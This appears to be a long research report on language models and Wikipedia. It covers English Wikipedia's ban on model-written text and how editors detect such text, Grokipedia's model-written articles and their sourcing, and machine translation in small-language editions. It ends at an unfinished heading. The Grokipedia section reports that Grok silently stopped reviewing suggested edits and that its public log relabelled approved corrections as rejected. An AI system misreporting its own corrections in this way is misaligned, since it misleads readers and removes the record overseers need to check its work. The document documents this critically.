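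Wikipedia's information page on large language models explains the rule but has no official force. It limits basic copyediting to spelling, punctuation, simple formatting and small corrections such as splitting an overlong sentence. Anything that needs real rephrasing counts as rewriting. The woman writing about the Hesk Dam could therefore ask a chatbot to correct her spelling, but not to turn her angry first sentence into the neutral final version.

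The other exception lets editors translate articles from another language's Wikipedia. Heise online reports that the translator must know the other language well enough to confirm that the translation is correct, and must check the original article's sources.

The ban also does not cover many indirect uses. An editor may ask a chatbot for an outline, a critique of a paragraph, or a list of contradictions within an article. The information page warns that such advice is unreliable and tells editors not to paste model output into drafts. It also lets them strike out talk-page comments that a model obviously wrote.

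The rule is a guideline, though press reports often call it a policy. Editors should generally follow it, but occasional exceptions are allowed. It applies only to the English edition. The Spanish edition had already banned editors from using models to create or expand articles, without the exceptions written into the English rule, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use*. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of how Korean Wikipedia adopted a language model, describes the rules as developing unevenly across editions.

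### The arguments over a ban

Supporters mainly argue that model-written text breaks the rules too often and takes too long to check. Wiki Education's staff frequently find that a chatbot has cited a real source for a claim that the source doesn't contain. A reviewer can discover this only by reading the source. A chatbot user can produce a paragraph in seconds, so a handful of careless users can create more work than volunteer reviewers can handle. By early 2026 editors were dealing with more and more complaints about language models, and 404 Media described them as "overwhelmed".

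The ban reduces this work because editors who are reasonably sure that a model wrote a passage can act without first finding a specific error in it. Anyone who wants to keep the passage must show that it complies with the content rules, and the information page warns that other editors may well dispute the attempt.

Critics of a total ban can point out that Wikipedia's content rules apply to the text, whatever tool produced it. If every claim in a paragraph is verifiable and the tone is neutral, readers gain nothing from its removal. The article "Artwork title" began as raw ChatGPT output in December 2022 and still exists. The ban also stops careful editors, such as those interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia*, who checked their models' output against sources and rewrote much of it before adding it.

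The same interviews also support the ban. Experienced editors could correct a model because they already knew what an article should look like, but new editors had to make the same judgements before they had learned how. A rule that let only skilled editors use models would need someone to decide who is skilled, which fits badly with an encyclopedia that anyone can edit.

Wiki Education has a gentler procedure for its own participants. When Pangram flags text in an article, staff remove it and ask the participant to quote the passage in the source that supports each claim. If the participant can, the text can go back in. This tests verifiability and protects people whose writing was wrongly flagged. But it depends on paid staff and on participants who answer their emails, so volunteers could hardly do it for every new paragraph on Wikipedia. The labour required seems to me the strongest argument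 for the ban, and that argument would weaken if software could reliably check claims against their sources. Wiki Education is looking for such a tool.

Some supporters also value human authorship for its own sake. The editor Barkeep49 told Adair that Wikipedians care that people write their content, and hoped readers would come to see the advantages. David Lovett, another veteran editor, liked the spirit of the rule but thought it wasn't strict enough.

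### How editors find and remove it

People still do much of the detection. Volunteers at WikiProject AI Cleanup maintain a guide to identifying model-written text and a noticeboard where anyone can report it. The text is easiest to identify when someone has pasted a chatbot's whole reply. Alex Lum, an Australian administrator, told Information Age that people forget to delete the chatbot's closing offer to rewrite the text.

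Style is weaker evidence. Lum notes that many volunteers treat dashes as a sign of AI, although Wikipedia's own style uses them. The guideline states that some people write like chatbots, and it requires more than stylistic signs before editors punish anyone. Editors are supposed to check whether the text follows the content rules and what else the person has recently added.

Once editors have identified a model-written article, they have several ways to deal with it:

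- An administrator can delete it at once if it is obviously machine-made and nobody has reviewed it. The conditions are technical, and the information page says they seldom apply.
- Editors can nominate it for the usual week-long deletion discussion.
- A reviewer can move it out of the encyclopedia into draft space, if the subject is notable and somebody is likely to rewrite the text properly.

Wikipedia has added software to detect chatbot output since the ban. A filter that logs possible AI text had been running since December 2025, and in September 2026 editors gained another for citations that may have come from a chatbot. Later that month the English edition began warning people who paste text containing hidden data from the major chatbots, and the other editions got the same warning on 8 October. The warning should stop some newcomers who don't know the rule, but it won't appear if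 the text lacks the hidden data.

The copyediting exception is especially hard to police. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared human text with text that models had written or edited. The edited text had no consistent style that would identify it, although "notably" was 27 times as frequent as in human writing and "consequently" about 21 times. But some of the requests to the models, such as making text flow better or writing a more interesting beginning, went well beyond basic copyediting. A model that only corrected commas would leave far fewer traces, and an editor who asked for more could remove the telltale words by hand.

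### What the ban can't reach

Even with the ban, editors can't remove model-written text that nobody recognises, including text added before the ban. Tech Newsday expects such text to survive mainly on pages that few editors watch. A sceptical reader will probably see a false claim about a president within hours, but one about the weir upstream of the Hesk Dam could remain for years.

Translation leaves another opening. If an edition with looser rules accepts a model-written article, an editor can translate it into English under the exception. The translator must check the sources, but the choice of what to include and how to frame it will still be the model's. (Small editions have had much more trouble with machine translation than English has.)

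Model-written sources are a larger problem, because an editor can use them without breaking the ban. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues sampled 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for detector errors. They estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. That is more than twice Pew's 10%, perhaps because Pew counts the pages its detector flagged without correcting for errors.

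The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local groups, and 11.6% on the few hundred best connected, which include Wikimedia's own. Sticking to prominent sources therefore reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which found signs of AI use in about 9% of them, mostly in small local papers. Brooks and colleagues found that GPTZero gave as many as 20% of the 2024 press releases from United Nations country offices a score of at least 0.5 for AI authorship, compared with under 1% before 2022.

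Wikipedia's information page tells editors not to cite works that models created, unless a reliable outlet published them and verifiably checked their accuracy. Editors can't easily apply this advice because newspapers don't always disclose how they produced an article, and readers can't see what checks the newspaper made.

Suppose a local newspaper has a model turn the dam operator's press release into a news story, and the story presents overfishing as the accepted cause of the salmon's decline. The newspaper has an editor and prints corrections, so it looks like a reliable source. A Wikipedia editor summarises the story by hand and cites it properly. The Wikipedia article now repeats the model's framing, but nothing in the ban gives anyone a reason to remove it, because no model wrote any of the article's text.

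## What changes when a model writes the whole encyclopedia?

Under English Wikipedia's ban, people are supposed to write the articles and take responsibility for the sources. On Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched on 27 October 2025, the language model Grok writes the articles, picks the sources and decides whether to accept readers' corrections.

Grokipedia opened with about 885,000 articles. By August 2026 its landing page listed over 6 million (DiResta and Robertson, 2026, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*). That is close to the size of the English Wikipedia, and no other model-written encyclopedia is nearly as large.

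### How Grok writes and corrects articles

xAI has explained little about the process. Musk said programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete", as Adair (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*. Wikipedia's licence allows this kind of copying.

The choice of articles at launch fits Musk's description. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* that a Wikipedia article with few views had a 0.5% chance of being included in Grokipedia, while one with very many views had an 83% chance. Nearly every Grokipedia entry had a Wikipedia article with the same title. Grokipedia therefore began with Wikipedia's coverage, minus the less popular subjects. The weir upstream of the Hesk Dam has no Wikipedia article, so it would have had almost no chance of an entry. The five million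 articles added since then may cover a wider range of subjects.

Grokipedia's readers can highlight a passage and suggest a change, but they can't edit the text themselves. Grok approves or rejects each suggestion and gives a reason. In the first months the median decision took about three minutes, whereas a Wikipedia dispute can last for years. DiResta and Robertson collected 225,496 suggestions and found that 57.8% came from xAI's own automated accounts. Thirteen people made 42.6% of the rest. Grok approved about three-quarters of the factual corrections.

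Around 24 April 2026, the reviews stopped without announcement. By August, about 13,000 suggestions were awaiting review. DiResta and Robertson also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date, and found no change in the text of any page.

Grokipedia began accepting edits again at the end of September. *Briefing* (Silverman, 2026) then checked Grokipedia's pages on ten countries that had changed leaders since April, and eight of the pages named the wrong head of government. The page on the United Kingdom still listed Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Wikipedia's editors had updated their page the day he took over.

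The public log of corrections is unreliable too. In March, Grok apparently rewrote much of the encyclopedia at once. The site then relabelled many approved suggestions as rejected, because the passages they referred to no longer existed. Nine of ten approved edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejected, though the article seems to include them.

Grok chooses the sources under instructions that xAI has not published. Outsiders can see which outlets an article cites, but not whether xAI told Grok to prefer some and avoid others.

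### What Grok copied and what it rewrote

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 articles, 99.8% of the site, in the days after its launch. Of these, 56% carried a notice that their content came from Wikipedia.

To measure how similar the articles were, the researchers cut each one into overlapping passages of 250 tokens and used a model to turn every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared the embeddings of Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's passages with the formula that TrackStar uses for gradients, where 1 is the highest score. Articles with the notice averaged 0.90, and those without it averaged 0.77. Some articles without the notice were also copies. The one on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India repeats Wikipedia's mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

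Embeddings can miss small but important changes, as Triedman and Mantzarlis acknowledge. Suppose Grok took the sentence "Fisheries studies attribute most of the fall to the Hesk Dam" and replaced "Fisheries studies" with "Activists". The passage would probably still score high, but a reader would no longer know that the claim came from published research.

Grok rewrote contested subjects most. Of 2,056 articles that Wikipedia's editors class as controversial, 93% lacked the notice, compared with 44% of all articles on the site. Biographies and articles on politics, history, religion and business also tended to lack it, while articles on sport, computing and biology tended to have it.

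Grok was also much more likely to rewrite the articles in Wikipedia's top quality classes than its short, unfinished ones, many of which it kept. Hadad and colleagues similarly found that the number of references was the strongest predictor of a rewrite, even after they controlled for recent edits and disputes. Grokipedia thus replaced a lot of the text on which volunteers had spent the most effort.

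### Longer articles, thinner references

In *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited articles with the 17,790 counterparts they found on Grokipedia in November 2025. They combined eight measures of similarity into one score, and the pairs fell into two clusters, with 34% very alike and 66% far apart. That 66% is higher than the 44% without a notice, probably because the most-edited articles include many contested ones.

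| | Wikipedia, similar pairs | Grokipedia, similar pairs | Wikipedia, different pairs | Grokipedia, different pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per article | 5,062 | 5,125 | 6,915 | 8,983 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 16.9 |
| References per 1,000 words | 34 | 21 | 35 | 21 |

The rewritten articles are 30% longer and much harder to read. Their reading level of 16.9 corresponds roughly to the end of a university degree, while Wikipedia's versions suit a pupil aged about 16.

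The paper attributes the differences mainly to the rewritten articles. That is true of length and reading level, but the table shows almost the same drop in references in both groups. Grok seems to have left out many references even where it kept Wikipedia's wording.

Triedman and Mantzarlis, however, found that Grokipedia as a whole cited about twice as many sources as the matching Wikipedia articles. Both findings can be right. Most Wikipedia articles are short and have few references, so a much longer version can easily have more in total, but the most-edited articles already have hundreds. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025; updated with new data in October 2026) reports an average of 337 citations on Wikipedia and 258 on Grokipedia for 1,000 heavily edited subjects.

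None of these studies checked whether the sources support the text, as Wikipedia's verifiability rule requires. An article could meet that rule with few references if each source covered a long passage, or fail it despite having many.

### The sources Grok chose

Triedman and Mantzarlis rated the citations with Wikipedia's perennial sources list:

| Rating on Wikipedia's list | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
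|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

In Grokipedia, 5.5% of articles cited at least one blacklisted source, compared with 0.6% in Wikipedia. Part of the gap is explained by Grokipedia's longer articles, which have more chances to include a bad source. Among Grokipedia's articles on controversial subjects, the figure was 21.7%.

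Grokipedia also cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, 42 times and InfoWars, a conspiracy website, 34 times. Wikipedia cited neither. These are a handful among tens of millions of citations, and a citation alone doesn't show how an article used the source. Grokipedia's article on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory about deaths among the Clintons' associates, cites InfoWars for what InfoWars itself published, which Wikipedia's rules sometimes allow. But the passage also sets out the website's case for looking "beyond mainstream dismissals", with no independent source to assess it. An editor applying due weight would probably cut that part.

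Some of the sources Grokipedia cites are conversations with Grok. The researchers found 1,050 links to chats that users of Musk's social network X had with Grok and then shared. In one, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. The answer included a warning that part of it was speculative, but a claim from it appears near the start of Verhofstadt's Grokipedia article, with the chat cited as the source. The Hesk Dam's operator could likewise ask Grok for the best case that overfishing killed the salmon, share the reply, and perhaps see it cited in an article. Wikipedia's editors would reject the chat as a source because nobody independent had checked it.

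Mohammadi and Yasseri measured political leaning by scoring the news outlets that each article cites, using data on the outlets' social media audiences. The scores barely changed in articles where Grokipedia stayed close to Wikipedia. In the group of articles that differed more from Wikipedia's, Grokipedia cited more right-leaning outlets on average, although many individual articles shifted to the left. The rightward shift was strongest in religion, history, and literature and art. The outlets that Grokipedia cited most in this group were still predominantly left-leaning, so Grok reduced Wikipedia's lean towards liberal sources without reversing it.

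An earlier version of the study, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025), suggests that Grokipedia's creators may have chosen this pattern deliberately, because the shift is larger on some contested subjects. The pattern could also be unintended. Grok rewrites contested articles most, and if it searches the web afresh for each rewrite, it will find different outlets from those Wikipedia's editors prefer. Only xAI's instructions could show which explanation is right.

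Mehdizadeh and colleagues sorted nearly 600,000 citations by type, using data from September 2026. News made up 43.5% of citations on Wikipedia and 30.9% on Grokipedia, while academic work made up about 27% on Wikipedia and about 10% on Grokipedia. The share of posts, personal blogs and other user-generated material was 4.9 times as high on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, and the share of material from think tanks and campaigning organisations was 2.7 times as high.

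This seems to contradict Triedman and Mantzarlis, who counted 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites and only two among Wikipedia's. The results probably differ because Wikipedia's editors often cite scholarly books, either without a link or through Google Books. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified these citations by the book, so they counted as academic, but they don't add to a count of academic websites. The two studies also cover different articles, almost a year apart.

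The newer study used a language model to sort the sources, and the model was unreliable on hard cases, such as telling news from opinion. The fall in academic sources is too large for these errors to explain, and it appeared in all four broad subject areas studied. Wikipedia's rules rank academic work among the best sources, so Grok has departed further from Wikipedia's rules of evidence than from Wikipedia's choice of subjects.

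### Praise, blame and mistakes

Grokipedia resembles Wikipedia more in its framing than in its sourcing. Hadad and colleagues mapped which people and organisations support or oppose each other in both encyclopedias' articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. More than three-quarters of those people and organisations had much the same position on both maps.

The researchers then had a model label the sentences in each article's introduction for praise and for emphasis on conflict. Levels of both were moderately correlated between the two encyclopedias, with clear exceptions. Grokipedia's introductions to Donald Trump, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth had more praise and less emphasis on conflict than Wikipedia's. Its articles on the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones and the activist Laura Loomer also had more praise.

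Triedman and Mantzarlis, by contrast, point to Grokipedia's articles on Starmer and on Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, which emphasize controversies more than Wikipedia's do. The researchers picked these two articles because they differed so much from Wikipedia's, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is. Vlahos and colleagues, who had models rate the neutrality of politicians' biographies, also measured more ideological bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia.

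Whether an article attributes an opinion or states it as fact can matter as much as its tone. Grokipedia's article on media bias in the United States opens by defining the subject as the "empirically observed left-liberal slant" of major news outlets. Many people hold that view, and NPOV would let an article report it and attribute it to them by name. Grokipedia states it as fact and leaves bias in the other direction out of the definition.

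Nobody has published a large comparison of errors, but some people have checked the articles about themselves. Adair, a journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in his 5,600-word Grokipedia biography and none in his 700-word Wikipedia one. Grok had invented only seven of the 32. A second Grokipedia article attributed parts of his career to a baseball player with the same name. Both Grokipedia articles were labeled as fact-checked by Grok.

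Bad sources cause some of the errors. In *Grokipedia*, his early review of the site, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger traced several inaccuracies in the first version to bad sources, and thought Grok lacked the judgement to doubt a source when others contradicted it. The original entry on DiResta claimed that her Stanford team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that the claim is false and came from a single hostile commentator.

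Adair also found that Grok is good at digging up details from obscure websites, and he thinks it can add balance to articles that need it. His own Wikipedia biography contains no criticism of his work and dwells on some trivial events. He suggests that Wikipedia's editors could use AI to find such gaps while continuing to write the articles themselves.

### The argument over who decides

Musk has called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda". The day after Grokipedia launched, he promised that it would surpass Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy" (Tuquero, 2025, *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*).

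There is a better case for an alternative to Wikipedia than those slogans. The news Wikipedia cites leans mildly liberal, and its volunteers decide which outlets are reliable. Critics who think those decisions are biased have to persuade the same volunteers to change them. If they fail, they can test a different standard only by building another encyclopedia. A model could also, in principle, apply the same standards to every article, whereas the outcome of a dispute on Wikipedia depends partly on which editors take part.

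Mohammadi and Yasseri reply that Wikipedia's openness lets people see bias and dispute it, whereas Grokipedia hides it in a model's behaviour. McGrady describes Grokipedia as a return to top-down control of knowledge. If the dam's operator thinks Wikipedia treats it unfairly, it can read the discussion, see which editors made the decision and under which policy, and ask others to reconsider. On Grokipedia it would get a short explanation from Grok or, between April and September of this year, no answer.

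An open process lets outsiders study what went wrong, though it doesn't always prevent slanted articles and may be little comfort to people who lose an argument. Because Wikipedia keeps a public record of each deletion nomination, researchers could find out that editors nominate women's biographies sooner than men's. A similar study of Grokipedia would need a log whose past decisions keep their original labels.

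The ratings of Grokipedia's sources can't show which encyclopedia is more neutral. Wikipedians wrote the perennial sources list, and Musk objects partly to their judgement of sources, so a poor score on it confirms that Grokipedia departs from Wikipedia's standards, as he intended. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore also used ratings that combine several outside assessments of news sites. Sites of very low quality again made up about three times as large a share of Grokipedia's citations as of Wikipedia's. This result is harder to dismiss because it doesn't rely on Wikipedians' judgement, but someone who distrusts mainstream journalism may distrust those assessors too, and neither set of ratings covers most of the citations.

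In a fairer test, people of different political views would first agree on a set of sources for one subject, then check how well each encyclopedia's article represents those sources. Plain facts can be checked without such a panel because they don't depend on anyone's politics. For example, Grokipedia got the name of Britain's prime minister wrong for more than two months.

### Use by other companies' chatbots

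Grokipedia's readership is hard to measure. Similarweb, a web traffic analytics company, estimated that the site had 6.7 million visits in June 2026. Yet the site's own counter shows over 83 million views for the article on Barack Obama alone, about a year's visits to the entire site at the June rate. The counter probably includes a lot of automated traffic.

Other companies' chatbots bring Grokipedia's articles to more people by citing them. DiResta and Robertson report that in March 2026 the search analytics company Ahrefs counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across several AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, roughly 70 times as many.

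These citations come from searches that chatbots run while answering, so they don't show that any model was trained on Grokipedia. If someone asks who governs Benin and the chatbot finds Grokipedia's outdated page, it may name the former president. Once Grok corrects the page, the next search can return the right name. But a model that had learned the old name in training could keep repeating it until its developer retrained the model, and it wouldn't cite Grokipedia as the source.

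No developer is known to have trained a model on Grokipedia, though it would be easy. The pages are public, and Triedman and Mantzarlis have released a nearly complete copy. Olmo 3, the best-documented recent model, can't have been pretrained on Grokipedia, because its web pages run only to the end of 2024. Developers of closed models don't publish their training data.

If a developer did include Grokipedia, the removal of duplicates would probably catch many of the articles that Grok copied from Wikipedia, but not the rewritten ones. A model would then learn from two versions of many contested subjects, and Grokipedia's version would often be the longer one. (What happens when later models learn from such text again and again is a separate question.)

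Grokipedia may also be changing the text of Wikipedia. According to Mehdizadeh and colleagues, Leung and Strumpf studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that those with a Grokipedia counterpart later got more views and more human edits. Editing increased more where the two versions differed more, so volunteers seem to be putting some of the extra work into articles that Grok rewrote.

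## What has machine-written text done to Wikipedias in small languages?

Bots and machine translation have filled several smaller Wikipedias with repetitive or unreadable articles. In some of these languages, Wikipedia also makes up much of the text available for training a model. People could therefore use models trained partly on bad articles to write more of them, and this loop could form sooner than in English. Researchers have documented the bad articles well, but nobody seems to have traced an error from one of them into a model.

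### Where Wikipedia is much of the available text

Wikipedia is a tiny part of the training data for a largely English model such as Olmo 3, but its share can be much larger in languages with far less text. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes an open collection of web text covering 1,868 language-script pairs, excluding English. In 70% of them, more than half of the documents came from websites related to Wikipedia or the Bible. About a third of the pairs have 100 documents or fewer, so a few dozen poor articles could make up most of a model's training text in one of these languages.

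The 70% figure partly reflects how the developers found the text. They used a program that recognises languages, but for many languages the only clean text it was trained on was the Bible, so it may miss pages written in a more casual style.

Wikipedia also affects which other pages enter the collection. The developers used each language's Wikipedia, if it had one, to set the cut-offs for some of their filters. They also listed each language's most common words and kept only documents that contained at least two of them. Some Wikipedias contained so much English that English words got onto the lists, and the developers had to correct this.

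*Apertus* (2025) describes an open Swiss model trained on this collection and on a cleaned multilingual Wikipedia. Its developers added a stricter quality filter for the 20 languages with the most web text, but not for the rest, which had too little text to discard any more of it.

The rest of the web isn't always a better source. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, an older web collection. At least 29.8% of the documents appeared to be machine-translated, and another 21.9% were in Hebrew.

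### Articles from bots and templates

Programs were writing Wikipedia articles long before language models did. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025), a systematic review of research on automated writing for Wikipedia, reports that the first Wikipedia bot turned US census results into articles. It also reports that programs generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. In the Egyptian Arabic edition, a single user generated over a million articles of disputed quality.

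Saied Alshahrani and colleagues estimated that bots wrote 99% of the Wikipedia articles in Cebuano and 90% in Waray, two languages of the Philippines. They estimated 68% for Swedish, so bot writing isn't limited to languages with few speakers.

A typical bot of this kind takes facts from a database and puts them into a fixed sentence, such as "X is a village in Y with Z inhabitants." If the database is wrong, the article is wrong too, but the bot won't invent a reason why the village matters. A language model composes new sentences, so it can add praise, drop a doubt or make up a fact. These bots mainly affect coverage, because they add articles on whatever subjects have a database.

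Well-known subjects have fewer automated articles. Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, checked articles on subjects such as democracy and pilgrimage in 20 editions. He flagged articles that editors had created with Wikimedia's translation tool and those that accounts with bot-like names had created or mostly edited. In Vietnamese, he flagged only 13%, probably because people write about such subjects themselves and leave the long lists of places to bots. In Swahili, he flagged 44 of 106 (41.5%).

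### An audit of the non-English editions

Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, ran every non-English edition through the kind of cleaning that developers normally use on messy web pages. They removed characters from scripts that the language doesn't use, then articles with exactly the same text, then near-copies. For near-copies they used a measure called Jaccard similarity:

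similarity = pieces of text found in both articles / pieces found in either

If two articles share 90 short pieces of text and each has five that the other lacks, their similarity is 90/100, or 0.9. The researchers removed articles that scored above 0.85.

| Cleaning step | Articles removed | Characters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign scripts | 0.01% | 3.33% |
| Exact copies | 1% | 0.16% |
| Near-copies | 28.33% | 8.18% |
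| All three | 29.36% | 11.68% |

Removing duplicate articles shrank some Wikipedias far more than others. Removing near-copies cut 80% of the 6.1 million articles in Cebuano and 58% of the 1.3 million in Vietnamese. Removing exact copies cut almost 60% of the articles in Yoruba, and many of those copies contained only a word meaning "Reference". In Dagbani, a language of Ghana, 48 articles about different places had identical text.

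Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four tiers by how much text survived filtering. The top tier included editions in 113 of the languages with the fewest resources, and they take this as a sign of dedicated moderators. That may be too generous, because the filters mostly detect repetition. Machine-translated nonsense would pass if each article were different and used the right alphabet. The filters can also remove correct text, such as a village's population in an article made from a template.

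The researchers also tested whether the removed text had been useful for training. They trained pairs of very small models in 50 languages, one on the full edition and one on the cleaned version, and compared how well they identified a text's topic. Most scores differed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cleaning improved the score for Cebuano by 12% but lowered it by 0.12 for Acehnese, an Indonesian language whose edition had only 13,000 articles before cleaning. When the researchers instead removed the same number of articles at random, the models did worse on average, which suggests that the filters had mostly removed text of little value.

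For Acehnese, cleaned text gave better results when the researchers adapted an existing multilingual model instead of training one from scratch. Repetitive text may improve a model trained from scratch but worsen one already trained on related languages.

The experiments show that repetitive articles can waste training or weaken a model. But the models tested classify text rather than write it, so the experiments don't show that a chatbot would repeat a false claim or an invented word from Wikipedia.

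### The Greenlandic edition

Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users contributed to its Wikipedia over two decades. On 12 September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition.

The committee's statement, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, describes most of the articles as short or unintelligible. Some of the text came from experimental Greenlandic translation programs and, more recently, from tools such as Google Translate. The only active administrator, who has academic expertise in Greenlandic, had to find and delete the nonsense. The committee feared that the edition could harm the language, and also mentioned that people in Greenland seemed to view the project negatively. It decided that any remaining content should move to the Incubator, where volunteers develop new editions.

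Eurac Research's *Greenland*, citing a 2025 MIT report, attributes much of the Greenlandic Wikipedia's text to people who didn't speak the language. Their translations contained grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd claims. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the edition, found many pages that looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders. English Wikipedia allows editors to use machine translation only if they know the other language well, but only fluent volunteers can enforce such a rule.

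The Scots Wikipedia had a similar problem without machine translation. In 2020, journalists reported that someone who didn't speak Scots had created or edited half of its articles. *A Survey of Corpora for Germanic Low-Resource Languages and Dialects* (2023) calls that person's writing a parody of the language. In both cases, the edition had too few fluent readers to notice bad text and remove it quickly. Machine translation makes this easier to repeat, because the contributor no longer has to make up the sentences.

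Closing an edition doesn't remove its text from existing training data. The web pages in *FineWeb2* date from 2013 to April 2024, so any Greenlandic articles among them predate the closure. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model learned the errors in those articles.

Standard translation tests might not reveal that a program has picked up the habits of machine-made text, because some of them take their sentences from Wikipedia. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* simulated a test partly written by models by keeping the original English sentences but replacing the reference translations in other languages with translations by GPT-4o mini. In most cases, translation programs then scored higher, and sometimes their ranking reversed. A program with machine-like habits could therefore score better than one that writes like a native speaker.

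### English choices in translated articles

A fluent, accurate translation can also change an edition, because it carries over English editors' decisions about subjects, sources and emphasis. Suppose the people of the Hesk valley have their own language and a small Wikipedia. An article on the dam translated from English would include the fisheries studies and the operator's reply, but leave out anything that only the valley's newspaper had printed. Translation also couldn't provide an article on the weir upstream, because there is no English one to translate.

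The best-documented example comes from Korean Wikipedia, a much larger edition with experienced editors. In April 2025, a Korean editor released WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model to translate English articles and matches their links and templates to Korean ones. Only 55 editors used it in its first ten months, but it contributed to 11.1% of new articles and 27.0% of all added content, according to *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*.

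That study combined interviews with ten of those editors with an analysis of editing records. It found that WikiVault imported English Wikipedia's choices about what to include and how to present it. Korean editors adapted some of the imported text and worked on distinctively Korean subjects that the tool couldn't easily cover. When new articles arrived faster than people could check them, editors organised extra reviews and later limited the tool's use. Reviewers could find the text because Wikipedia's software tags every edit made with WikiVault. One of the study's authors belongs to Wikimedia Korea, which supported the tool, but the study reports the tool's problems quite openly.

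Mass translation could also displace sources. *Evaluating the diversity of scientific discourse on twenty-one multilingual Wikipedias* (2025) found that about 40% of the publications it counted appeared only in non-English editions. The paper warns that translating English Wikipedia on a large scale could push aside other cultures and their ways of presenting research. That risk is greatest if a translation replaces a local article or discourages someone from writing one, and there is no such risk if nobody was going to write the article.

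How much framing is at stake depends on the subject. Chen converted the opening sections of articles into embeddings and compared them across languages:

adjusted distance = distance for this subject − average distance for neutral subjects

The neutral subjects included chemical elements, numbers and colours, and he calculated their average separately for each pair of languages. The software matches some languages better than others, and without separate averages that difference would look cultural.

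Religion had the highest average, at +0.034, and science and technology the lowest, at −0.024. "Sacrifice" (+0.115) and "censorship" (+0.108) differed most between editions, while "evolution" and "democracy" were among the most alike. Two other embedding programs also ranked religion first and science last, but neither put religion clearly above the neutral subjects. A translation from English would therefore probably change more in an article on sacrifice than in one on evolution.

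Translation does not yet seem to have reduced these differences. Leaving out the translated and bot-made articles slightly lowered the average distance for religion, to +0.032, when it should have raised it if translation had reduced the differences. This is weak evidence, because Chen checked only some of the articles in most editions and could not detect translations made without Wikimedia's tool.

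Models' answers also vary by language. Chen cites a study in which the same model named Popov as the inventor of radio in Russian and Marconi in English and Italian. If those answers come partly from each language's own text, replacing that text with translations from English could make answers more alike across languages. Nobody seems to have tested this by training models with and without translated articles.

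English norms can improve other editions. Johnson and colleagues note that English Wikipedia holds medical articles to stricter sourcing standards, and a translated article on a disease would bring some of its sources with it. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) suggests that editors writing about a war their own community fought in could compare their article with those in editions from uninvolved communities, which tend to describe the war similarly. English speakers have fought in many wars, though, so the English edition would often be the wrong one to consult.

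### What readers gain

Without a translation, readers of a small edition may have no article at all. Chen looked up 150 fairly basic subjects, and 44 had no usable article in Swahili. The Korean study found that WikiVault's articles were longer and more widely viewed than comparable ones, so readers seem to use them.

Translation tools also save volunteers a lot of work. *Content Translation* (2015) describes the early use of Wikimedia's tool, which lets an editor correct a machine translation before publishing it. One experienced Catalan editor reported saving 70% of their time. In three months, editors published 900 articles with the tool, and other editors deleted fewer than 1% of them, a lower rate than for new articles in general. By 2020, editors had used it to translate half a million articles, according to *Architecture for a multilingual Wikipedia* (2020).

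The low deletion rate is encouraging, but most of the first users were experienced editors who had chosen to try the tool. In an edition with hardly any reviewers, the deletion rate could also be low because nobody had read the articles.

There is little evidence on whether later editors improve translated articles in small editions. Reeves and Simperl cite research that found more than half of Wikipedia articles never improve in quality, and a small edition has fewer people to improve them. Corrections to the original don't reach the translation automatically. If English editors corrected the fall in the Hesk valley's salmon catches from 60 percent to 40, the valley's own Wikipedia would keep the old figure until somebody there noticed.

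## Would repeated training entrench Wikipedia's norms, shift them or wear them away?

Nobody has tracked a Wikipedia norm through several generations of models, each trained on data that includes text from the previous one. Experiments on other kinds of norms and text suggest that Wikipedia's rarer subjects would disappear first, while political framing would shift towards the models' existing political bias. The size of both effects depends a lot on how much human writing stays in the training data.

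### Telling the three outcomes apart

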